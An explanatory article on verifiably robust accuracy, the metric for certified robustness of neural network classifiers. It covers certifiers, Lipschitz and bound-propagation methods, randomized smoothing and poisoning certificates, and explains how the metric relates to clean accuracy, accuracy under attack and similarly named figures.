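# Verifiably robust accuracy: how the metric is defined, what it guarantees and what it hides

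## What does it mean to certify a prediction?

Verifiably robust accuracy (VRA) measures how well a machine-learning classifier withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly and for which a program has proved that no change up to a stated size would alter the label. Researchers report it mainly for neural networks that classify images, on standard collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Each example counted needs its own proof, so the meaning of the percentage depends on what one proof establishes.

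### Classifiers, adversarial examples and balls

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values in an image, and computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. Its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that match the labels on a test set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training.

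A good result on the test set is weak evidence about inputs very close to the test examples. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which noise too faint for a person to notice changes an image classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The altered image is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a network that still read an "eight" correctly after the worst change an attack could find in 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network answer "two".

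To measure how small a change to an image is, let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest single change, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within distance ε of an input x form the ball of radius ε around x. For inputs with only two coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by ε at once, while under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

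A radius means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, each value can change by at most about 0.03, but the ball's corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the centre.

### Local robustness

A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if its prediction is the same on the whole ball:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

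This condition does not involve the true label, so local robustness means that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and "dog" leads by a wide margin. The network may well be locally robust at that photograph, and a certificate for the prediction would then be valid. It would guarantee that no small change to the photograph can turn the wrong answer into the right one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a model "remains confidently wrong" throughout the neighbourhood.

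Some papers write the condition differently. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, requires every point of the ball to receive the correct label, so a misclassified input cannot count as robust. Knowing which version a paper uses helps in interpreting its percentages.

No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that any classifier that predicts more than one class has decision boundaries, and some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to them. The realistic aim is to keep the boundaries at least ε away from the inputs that matter, and test examples stand in for those inputs.

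### Certifiers

Being robust is different from being provably robust. Brau and colleagues contrast two classifiers to show this. One is a heavily trained network that is hard to fool, but nobody has a practical way to prove its robustness. The other is a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, even if that distance is tiny.

A certifier is a procedure that takes a classifier, an input and a radius ε and returns "certified" or "not certified". It is sound if "certified" always implies that the classifier is ε-locally robust at that input. Soundness makes a "certified" answer a proof of robustness, and the VRA figure depends on it (a later section covers certifiers that lack it). A certifier is complete if it returns "not certified" only when an adversarial example exists.

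Most certifiers in use are sound but incomplete. When one of them fails to certify a prediction, either an adversarial example exists inside the ball, or the prediction is robust and the method was too crude to prove it. Many tools separate these cases where they can by answering "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". In the 2025 neural network verification competition, a tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong result (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to prove it, because the organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on it.

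### A certificate worked through

The simplest certificate needs two numbers: the margin at x and a limit on how fast the margin can shrink. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between any two scores by at most L·d. The number L is a Lipschitz constant. If the margin at x is m, then anywhere in the ball of radius ε the winning class still leads every rival by at least

m − Lε.

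When m is greater than Lε, this lead is positive, so no other class scores as high as the predicted one anywhere in the ball, and the prediction is constant there. The argument works for every radius below m/L, so m/L is the certified radius.

If the margin is 0.9 and L = 2, the certified radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. At ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.3, so the certifier returns "certified". At ε = 0.5, the margin could fall by 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the certifier returns "not certified".

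That second answer does not show that an adversarial example exists at distance 0.5. The constant L bounds how fast the network can change anywhere in the input space, and the network may change much more slowly near x. If the gaps shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance around this input, the prediction holds at every distance below 0.9, and the certifier has failed to certify a robust prediction.

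The value of L also depends on what it limits. In the example it limits the change in the gap between two scores, which is the tighter of two versions that Leino and colleagues give. Their simpler version limits each score separately and assumes the worst case, in which the top score falls and a rival score rises, both at the maximum rate. If we know only that each score changes by at most 2 per unit, the gap can change by 4 and the certified radius drops to 0.225. The version in Brau and colleagues limits the change of the whole list of scores, which in the ℓ2 norm divides the example's original radius by √2, to about 0.32. The input at ε = 0.3 fails only under the version that limits each score separately.

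Leino and colleagues find a valid Lipschitz constant for the network by multiplying the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and the constant for common activation functions is 1. In an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the certificates are useless, so training has to keep the constant small and the margins wide. After that training, a certificate takes about as much computation as a prediction.

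### Why complete answers are expensive

A complete certifier would remove the ambiguity in "not certified", but ReLUs make complete certification computationally difficult. The ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every ReLU's state is fixed as active or inactive, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard linear program can answer the robustness question quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete method and applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰.

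Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One gap was in a small component that was meant to force each input to be near 0 or near 1 but accepted every value in between.

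Their own construction is short enough to follow. It starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, made of clauses that each need at least one of three conditions to hold. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let its output be

(sum over variables of |xᵢ − ½|) − (sum over clauses of a penalty).

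ReLUs can compute both parts with just one hidden layer. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, which makes the input a true-or-false assignment. A clause's penalty is then zero if the assignment satisfies the clause and positive otherwise, so the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. Checking whether the output reaches n/2 therefore has the same form as checking robustness, since both involve deciding whether a score reaches a threshold anywhere in a ball. A fast complete certifier would thus also solve the logic problem quickly.

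Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is in the class coNP, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) explain in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. The two differ because a single adversarial example proves that a violation exists, while proving that none exists requires an argument about every point in the ball.

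Approximation is also hard. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius. The hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, exact verification remains hard when small random noise is added to every weight. These results all concern the worst case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Results from complete solvers show that some are quite manageable.

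### Other routes to the same answer

**Bound propagation** computes limits on the network's outputs for the whole ball at once. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, Gowal and colleagues start with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and compute, layer by layer, limits that contain every value a unit can take. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is larger than the highest possible score of every other class. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but the limits can be very loose because the method doesn't track how units vary together. If two units both compute the same value between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. More refined methods such as CROWN bound each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed limits. They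 also give a lower bound on the margin, and the true minimum may be positive even when that bound is negative.

**Complete solvers** search for an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists serves as the certificate. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the network as a set of linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that could be in either state within the ball. Many ReLUs cannot switch within the ball and need no variable, which let them handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest. Other solvers use branch and bound, as described in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They compute a quick bound and, if it is inconclusive, split the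 problem into two cases according to the state of one ReLU and bound each case again. The α,β-CROWN tool, which came first in the 2025 competition, combines this with fast bound propagation. Complete solvers still run out of time on hard cases, so under a time limit every one of them is incomplete.

**Randomized smoothing**, as Cohen and colleagues use it, replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its outputs on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning class has probability at least p, with p above one half, the vote is constant within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64, so the prediction is certified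 at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 1. Nobody can compute the winning class's probability exactly for a neural network, so they estimate a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies and abstain if that limit is not above one half. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the underlying network, and it has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% per input in their experiments.

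## What does verifiably robust accuracy count, and how does it differ from certified accuracy?

To compute verifiably robust accuracy (VRA), researchers run a classifier and a certifier on every example in a test set and count the examples that the classifier labels correctly and the certifier certifies.

For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, let C(xᵢ) be 1 if the certifier returns "certified" at radius ε and 0 if it doesn't. Then

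VRA = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

A test set is only a sample of the inputs that a classifier might meet. Mangal and colleagues therefore also define VRA for a distribution D, the source from which the inputs come:

VRA(D) = probability, for x drawn from D, that F(x) = F\*(x) and C(x) = 1.

Here F\* is the function that gives each input its true label. Nobody can compute this second quantity directly for real photographs, so the test-set figure serves as an estimate of it. Mangal and colleagues call this estimate "empirical" VRA, meaning only that it comes from a sample.

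The certifier is part of the formula, so a VRA figure describes a classifier and a certifier together, at one radius and in one norm. Changing the certifier can change the figure a great deal, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) shows for a single MNIST network. A slow verifier based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, proved 22% of the inputs robust. The share rose to 36% when a quicker verifier based on linear programming ran first and the slow one handled only the remaining inputs. The slow verifier had failed to converge on some inputs, and the quick one could verify some of them. The true share of robust inputs was at most 48%.

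The effect can also be tiny. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that is formally proven correct. It gave a CIFAR-10 network a VRA of 35.95%, 0.22 percentage points below the figure from Leino and colleagues' ordinary program.

### Four groups of test points

Each test point is either correct or wrong, and either certified or not, which makes four groups. Suppose a test set of 1,000 points divides like this:

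| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| Wrong | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Four different percentages come out of this one table:

- Clean accuracy is the share of all points that are correct: 780/1,000 = 78%.
- VRA is the share of all points that are correct and certified: 600/1,000 = 60%.
- The certified ratio is the share of all points that are certified, right or wrong: 640/1,000 = 64%.
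- Precision on certified points is the share of certified points that are correct: 600/640 = 93.75%.

VRA counts only the top-left group and treats the other three alike, although they differ. The 180 correct but uncertified points may include some that are robust, if the certifier is incomplete. The 40 wrong but certified points stay wrong under every perturbation within the radius. For the 180 wrong and uncertified points, a small change to the input might produce the right answer.

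VRA equals the certified ratio times the precision on certified points, here 0.64 × 0.9375 = 0.60, so any two of these values determine the third. VRA also equals clean accuracy times the share of correctly classified points that the certifier can prove robust, which is 600/780, or about 77%.

Clean accuracy and the certified ratio together limit VRA but do not determine it. VRA cannot exceed the smaller of the two or fall below their sum minus 100%. Given only the 78% and the 64%, VRA could be anywhere from 42% to 64%.

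### Why a point must pass both checks

A classifier that answers "cat" for every input is locally robust everywhere and at any radius, because its prediction never changes. Its certified ratio is 100%, but its VRA is only the share of cats in the test set, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has ten classes of equal size. The VRA is lower because it also requires predictions to be correct. That requirement is less useful for detecting such classifiers when one class dominates. If 95% of the test images show healthy patients, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has a VRA of 95%.

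At the other extreme, a network can be accurate while the certifier can prove nothing about it. Leino and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way, and it reached a clean accuracy of 99.2%. It still classified 96.9% of the images correctly under a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), with changes of up to 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm. Its VRA at the same radius was 0.0%. A network they trained for certification had almost the same clean accuracy, 99.0%, but a VRA of 95.7%.

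The two networks have similar clean accuracy and similar accuracy under attack, where the second network kept 97.8%. The first network's VRA of zero doesn't mean that it has no robust predictions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 85.7% also had a VRA of zero, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 31.9%, so most of its correct predictions were fragile. VRA alone doesn't distinguish this network from the first.

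If a paper's definition of robustness requires the true label throughout the ball, its certifier rejects every wrong prediction. No point is then both wrong and certified, so the certified ratio equals VRA and the precision on certified points is 100% by definition. In the example above, such a certifier would accept 600 points instead of 640, and the VRA would still be 60%. A formula that mentions only certification therefore gives VRA if the certifier checks for the true label.

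### Where the name comes from

The name goes back at least to *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which presented a faster way to train networks that a verifier can handle. The paper defines "Verified Robust Accuracy (VRA)" as the percentage of test samples for which a sound method can verify that every point in the ball receives the true label. A sample therefore counts only if the network classifies it correctly. The paper also defines "Estimated Robust Accuracy (ERA)" as the percentage of test samples that withstand known attacks such as PGD. Mangal and colleagues later kept the abbreviation ERA but changed "estimated" to "empirical".

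*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which shares three of *MixTrain*'s four authors, brought both terms into computer security a year later. It trains networks to recognise malicious PDF files even after an attacker has edited them. It measures distance by the number of branches the attacker inserts into or deletes from the file's tree of objects, because an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball makes little sense for a PDF. One of its robustness properties lets the attacker insert material under any one of 42 branches. The branch that holds the pages alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ different inputs to the classifier, far too many to test one by one. VRA carries over easily to this setting because it needs only a set of allowed changes and a certifier for that set.

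Chen and colleagues, however, measured VRA on an unusual test set of 3,416 malicious files and no harmless ones. A program that called every PDF malicious would score 100%, for the same reason that the always-"cat" classifier has a perfect certified ratio. VRA measured this way therefore needs to be reported with the false positive rate. Their robust model averaged a VRA of 92.27% over three properties and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files.

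In 2021, Leino and colleagues defined "verified-robust accuracy (VRA)" as the fraction of points that pass two separate checks, one for correct classification and one for certified robustness. They used the term for their own networks, for two earlier training methods and for the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, whose figures they labelled as probabilistic. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) repeats their definition almost word for word. It reports averages over five training runs on the smaller datasets and three on ImageNet, so its VRA figures describe a training method more than any single network.

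*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) also uses the name for weaker guarantees, because some mistakes matter little, such as confusing two similar kinds of land in a satellite photograph. The paper's "RTK VRA" counts a point when the true label belongs to a small set of top predictions and the certifier can prove a relaxed form of robustness for that set. "Affinity VRA" further requires that the set contain only classes the user has declared similar, for example highway, river and agricultural land. The relaxed version was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than ordinary VRA, but the two should not be ranked together because the relaxed version guarantees less.

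### Certified accuracy

Many papers report the same count as VRA under the name "certified accuracy". An early example is *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which describes certified accuracy as a standard metric for certified defences and cites three other papers for it.

Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise inside a network and averages the scores over many draws of the noise. Differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record in a database can affect a published result, supplies a limit on how far a small change to the image can move these averages. If the top class stays ahead even in the worst case, PixelDP certifies the prediction. The calculation gives each input a certified size, and the user picks a threshold T, which plays the part of ε. Lecuyer and colleagues then report three metrics:

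- conventional accuracy: correct points / all points
- certified accuracy: points that are correct and have a certified size of at least T / all points
- precision on certified examples: points that are correct and have a certified size of at least T / points with a certified size of at least T

The second metric is VRA at radius T. One of their ImageNet networks had a conventional accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. Cohen and colleagues use "certified accuracy" in the same sense for randomized smoothing. They count a point at radius r if the vote is correct and its certified radius is at least r, and they count an abstention as a failure.

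"Certified robust accuracy" is usually another name for verifiably robust accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) defines it as the average result of a verifier that takes the true label as an input, so an example counts only if the model classifies it correctly.

Precision on certified points measures how far a user can trust a prediction that comes with a certificate, not how often a certificate is available. A certifier that accepted only ten of the 1,000 points in the example, all of them classified correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a VRA of 1%.

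*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a similar case. It certifies models that predict an angle and treats a prediction as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. At a radius of 0.15, the new method's "absolute certified accuracy", which is the VRA count, was 95%, while two other methods had 39% and 2%. The "conditional certified accuracy", which is the precision, was near 100% for all three. The paper abbreviates the absolute version as ACR, which most of the field uses for average certified radius, a different quantity.

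PixelDP has a further variant, "robust precision", which is the share of certified predictions that are correct when the inputs come from an attack. Lecuyer and colleagues report 93.9% for CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 0.05, where the network made certified predictions for a little over 60% of the images. That might be the more useful number for a system that can ignore the remaining images or pass them to a person, but it would be badly misleading for one that must act on every image.

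### The certified ratio

The certified ratio includes confident mistakes, so it can make an improvement look larger than it is. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) report both this ratio and the VRA count, which they call "certified robustness". Their system for recognising primates combines 25 networks, one for each species or family, with logical rules such as "every gorilla is a great ape". If an attacker fools one network, its answer may conflict with the others under these rules.

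In one test, the attacker could perturb the inputs of 10% of the networks by up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Without the rules, the certified ratio and the VRA count were both 47.62%, so every certified prediction was correct. With the rules, the certified ratio rose by 47 points to 94.49%, while the VRA count rose by 35 points to 82.88%. The 12-point difference consists of wrong predictions that the rules had made stable.

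Even where two papers use the same formula, "certified" can refer to different properties. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who cover part of an image with a patch, like a sticker on a road sign. Its system, HiCert, certifies an image if it can guarantee a warning for every patched version that the network misclassifies. The label may change, provided that the warning appears. Certifying images that the network already gets wrong is therefore worthwhile, since the guarantee covers their patched versions too.

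For patches that cover 2% of an ImageNet picture, HiCert at its most cautious setting had a certified ratio of 97.5% and a certified accuracy of 82.4%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 82.5%. An 82.4% VRA for local robustness would be extremely high, but HiCert's guarantee concerns detection, and it comes with many false alarms. The system also raised a warning on 83.4% of the unpatched images that it classified correctly.

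Zhou and colleagues also found that the main tables in the published version of PatchCensor, an earlier system, mistakenly gave results for different metrics under the same names. The PatchCensor team corrected this in an updated version.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* uses the most confusing name. It calls the share of inputs that a verifier can prove robust "empirical robust accuracy", and later just "robust accuracy". In most other papers, the first phrase means accuracy under a set of attacks. An incomplete verifier can understate robustness because it misses some robust inputs, while attacks can overstate it because they miss some fragile ones. It is also unclear which count the paper reports, because it defines the label y as the network's own prediction but then refers to y as the true class. The figure is a certified ratio under the first definition and a VRA under the second.

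### Certified fraction and certified accuracy in data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data instead of the input. A certificate then guarantees that the prediction for a test point would stay the same if the attacker added or removed up to a given number of training examples.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method by Levine and Feizi, provides such certificates by voting. It splits the training set into, say, 50 separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes the most common answer. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote and narrow the gap between two classes by at most two. If "cat" leads "dog" by 21 votes, adding or removing ten examples still leaves it ahead by at least one.

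The natural measure for this method counts the test points that are both correct and certified, as VRA does. The paper that introduced DPA called this measure "certified accuracy". Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) renamed it "certified fraction" in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They used "certified accuracy" for the lowest accuracy that any single allowed attack could cause on the whole test set.

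Suppose a classifier gets two test points right, and an attacker can change enough training examples to spoil either prediction but not both at once. Neither point can be certified on its own, so verifiably robust accuracy is 0%. But at least one prediction always stays correct, so certified accuracy is 50%.

The two quantities take a worst case and an average in opposite orders:

certified fraction = average over test points of the worst result that any attack can cause at that point

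certified accuracy = worst result, over all attacks, of the average over test points

Worst-case accuracy under data poisoning can be calculated by letting the attacker choose a new poisoned training set for each test point, or only one for all of them. The first figure can never be larger than the second, because the attacker has more freedom. A real attacker poisons the training set once, and the same poisoned data affects every prediction. In ordinary VRA, the attacker does choose a separate change for each input, so the two calculations give the same answer. The distinction would return if the attacker had to apply one fixed pattern of noise to every image.

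Wang and colleagues measured the difference between certified fraction and certified accuracy for attacks that add or remove a single training example. It was zero on MNIST and at most 0.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the certified fraction was 68.11% and the certified accuracy was 69.07%. We can infer little about larger attacks from these small gaps, because the comparison doesn't report exact certified accuracy for those attacks, which is slow to calculate.

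### How to tell which figure a paper reports

The table gives the common names, with the values from the 1,000-point example.

| Name in the paper | Points counted | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, conventional or standard accuracy | Correct | All test points | 78% |
| Verified robust accuracy, certified accuracy, certified robust accuracy, absolute certified accuracy, certified fraction (poisoning) | Correct and certified | All test points | 60% |
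| Certified ratio | Certified, right or wrong | All test points | 64% |
| Rejection rate, in *Relaxing Local Robustness* | Not certified | All test points | 36% |
| Precision on certified examples, conditional certified accuracy | Correct and certified | Certified points | 93.75% |
| Certified accuracy (poisoning), as Wang, Levine and Feizi use it | Correct under the worst single attack | All test points | Needs more than the four groups |

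The surest way to tell which metric a figure reports is to find its formula and check whether the true label appears in it, either directly or as an input to the certifier. If it doesn't, the figure is a certified ratio. If it does, the denominator shows whether the figure is VRA or precision.

Mangal and colleagues note that papers on randomized smoothing usually evaluate on 1% of the ImageNet validation set to save time. That is 500 images, so each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the reported accuracy.

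When a paper gives no formula, comparing its reported figure with clean accuracy can help show what the figure measures. VRA can never exceed the clean accuracy of the same classifier. HiCert's 97.5% is above its clean accuracy of 82.5%, so it cannot be the share of all test points that are both correctly classified and certified.

At a radius of zero there is nothing to perturb, so the certified ratio is 100%, and VRA and precision both equal clean accuracy. With randomized smoothing, the certified ratio and VRA start slightly lower because the classifier sometimes abstains. As the radius grows, fewer points can be certified, so VRA and the certified ratio can only fall or stay level. Precision can rise, because the points that lose their certificates first are often ones the classifier gets wrong. A "certified accuracy" that rises with the radius for one fixed classifier is therefore a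 precision.

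## How does it differ from clean accuracy and accuracy under attack?

Two other figures lie between VRA and clean accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of test points that a classifier still labels correctly after researchers have run a chosen set of attacks on each one. True robust accuracy is the share of points that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Computing it exactly takes a complete certifier that finishes on every point, which is rarely practical for large networks. The other three figures limit it from both sides:

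VRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ ERA ≤ clean accuracy.

### Why the figures come in this order

Each figure is a count of test points divided by the same total. The order therefore holds if every point that counts towards one figure also counts towards the next.

If a point x counts towards VRA, the classifier labels it correctly and the certifier returns "certified". A sound certifier does that only if the classifier is locally robust at x, so the point also counts towards true robust accuracy.

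If the classifier is correct and locally robust at x, it gives every input in the ball x's true label. An attack has to return an input from the ball, so it cannot produce a wrong label, and x counts towards ERA.

Finally, the classifier must label a point correctly if the point survives every attack, so the point also counts towards clean accuracy. This is because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, and that attack would succeed if the classifier already mislabelled the point.

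### When the order can fail

The argument assumes that all four figures are for the same classifier, test points, norm and radius. It also assumes that the certifier is sound and that the attacks are allowed to leave the input unchanged.

Mismatched radii are easy to overlook. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a network's Lipschitz constant during training until its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 76.93%, an accuracy under attack of 53.04% and a certified accuracy of 63.06%. The certified accuracy can exceed the accuracy under attack here because the attack could move an image by 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, while the certificates cover only 36/255, or about 0.14. Each radius is customary in its own branch of research. The network's true robust accuracy is between 63.06% and 76.93% at the smaller radius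 and at most 53.04% at the larger one.

If VRA is instead measured at a larger radius than ERA, it still cannot exceed ERA, because a prediction that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one.

If verified accuracy and accuracy under attack are measured with different norms, either may be higher, because neither ball has to contain the other. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 0.14, which is more than an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 allows. But the corners of that ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.43 from the image, which puts them outside the ℓ2 ball.

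With randomized smoothing, the attack has to target the majority vote, because attacking the underlying network measures the ERA of a different classifier. Leino and colleagues point out that, even with a small error rate, some certificates are likely to be wrong in a test set with thousands of points. VRA could therefore slightly exceed true robust accuracy.

The condition about unchanged inputs matters because an attack program that starts from a misclassified image may end on one that the network classifies correctly. The original image still has to count as a failure. If all the conditions hold and ERA is still below VRA, the evaluation contains an error.

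### Three parts of the gap

The difference between clean accuracy and VRA is the sum of three smaller differences:

clean accuracy − VRA = (clean accuracy − ERA) + (ERA − true robust accuracy) + (true robust accuracy − VRA).

The gap between clean accuracy and verifiably robust accuracy consists of three groups of correctly classified points: those that an attack has broken, those that have an adversarial example the attacks missed, and those that are robust but that the certifier could not prove robust.

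In the earlier example with 1,000 test points, the classifier got 780 right and the certifier certified 600 of those. Suppose attacks succeed on 90 of the remaining 180 and fail on another 30 that are breakable. The other 60 are robust.

| Correctly classified points | Number | Clean accuracy | ERA | True robust accuracy | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 600 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
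| Robust but not certified | 60 | Counted | Counted | Counted | No |
| Breakable, but the attacks failed | 30 | Counted | Counted | No | No |
| Broken by an attack | 90 | Counted | No | No | No |
| Share of all 1,000 points | | 78% | 69% | 66% | 60% |

The gap of 18 percentage points consists of 9, 3 and 6. Without a complete certifier, researchers can observe only the first part and the sum of the other two. They would see 600 certified points, 90 broken ones and 90 that neither program could settle, but they couldn't tell that 60 of the unsettled points are robust and 30 are not. They could conclude only that true robust accuracy is between 60% and 69%.

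Stronger attacks lower the upper end of this range. In *MixTrain*, Wang and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, using 1,024 MNIST images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The standard PGD attack succeeded on 39.2% of the images. A new attack first searched the ball for promising regions and then ran PGD from there, and it succeeded on 56.2% in the same running time. At least 17 in every 100 images therefore had an adversarial example that PGD missed.

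The result also undermined an argument for trusting PGD. Madry and colleagues, who introduced this kind of training, had started PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the runs ended with similar results. They took this as a sign that no attack using the same kind of information could do much better. But the results were similar because the runs all missed the same hard-to-find regions.

A more precise certifier narrows the range by raising its lower end. Maleki and Adibi give an example in which a network classifies a handwritten eight. For each of the nine other digits, the certifier computes an upper limit on that digit's score minus the eight's score anywhere in the ball. It certifies the prediction if all nine limits are negative. A loose version of the method gave eight negative limits and one of +0.04, for the digit two, so it could not certify the prediction. With the same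 network and image, a tighter version lowered that limit to −0.18 and certified the prediction.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much a better certifier would raise VRA. Leino and colleagues certify predictions using an upper limit on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. They also found a lower limit by searching for steep directions. Using the lower limit would raise the CIFAR-10 VRA from about 58% to 64%, so even a perfect calculation of the constant could gain only about six points. The network's accuracy under PGD was 69.2%. The roughly five points between 64% and that figure are either fragile predictions that PGD missed or robust ones that need a different kind of proof.

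A complete certifier that finished on every point would produce an adversarial example for each of the 30 breakable points and a proof for each of the 60 robust ones, so ERA and VRA would both become 66%.

### The 2021 comparison

Leino and colleagues reported all three measurable figures for networks trained in four ways. Standard training does not optimize for robustness. KW trains with a certifier based on linear programming, BCP with Lipschitz limits calculated around each input, and GloRo, their own method, with a single Lipschitz limit for the whole network. The last column shows the share of inputs that the network classified correctly and the attack failed to break, but the certifier could not verify. All figures are percentages, and the radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

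| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | VRA | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 99.2 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| | KW | 98.9 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 3.8 |
| | BCP | 93.4 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 4.8 |
| | GloRo | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| | KW | 88.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 23.4 |
| | BCP | 92.4 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 17.9 |
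| | GloRo | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| | KW | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 5.3 |
| | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 10.8 |

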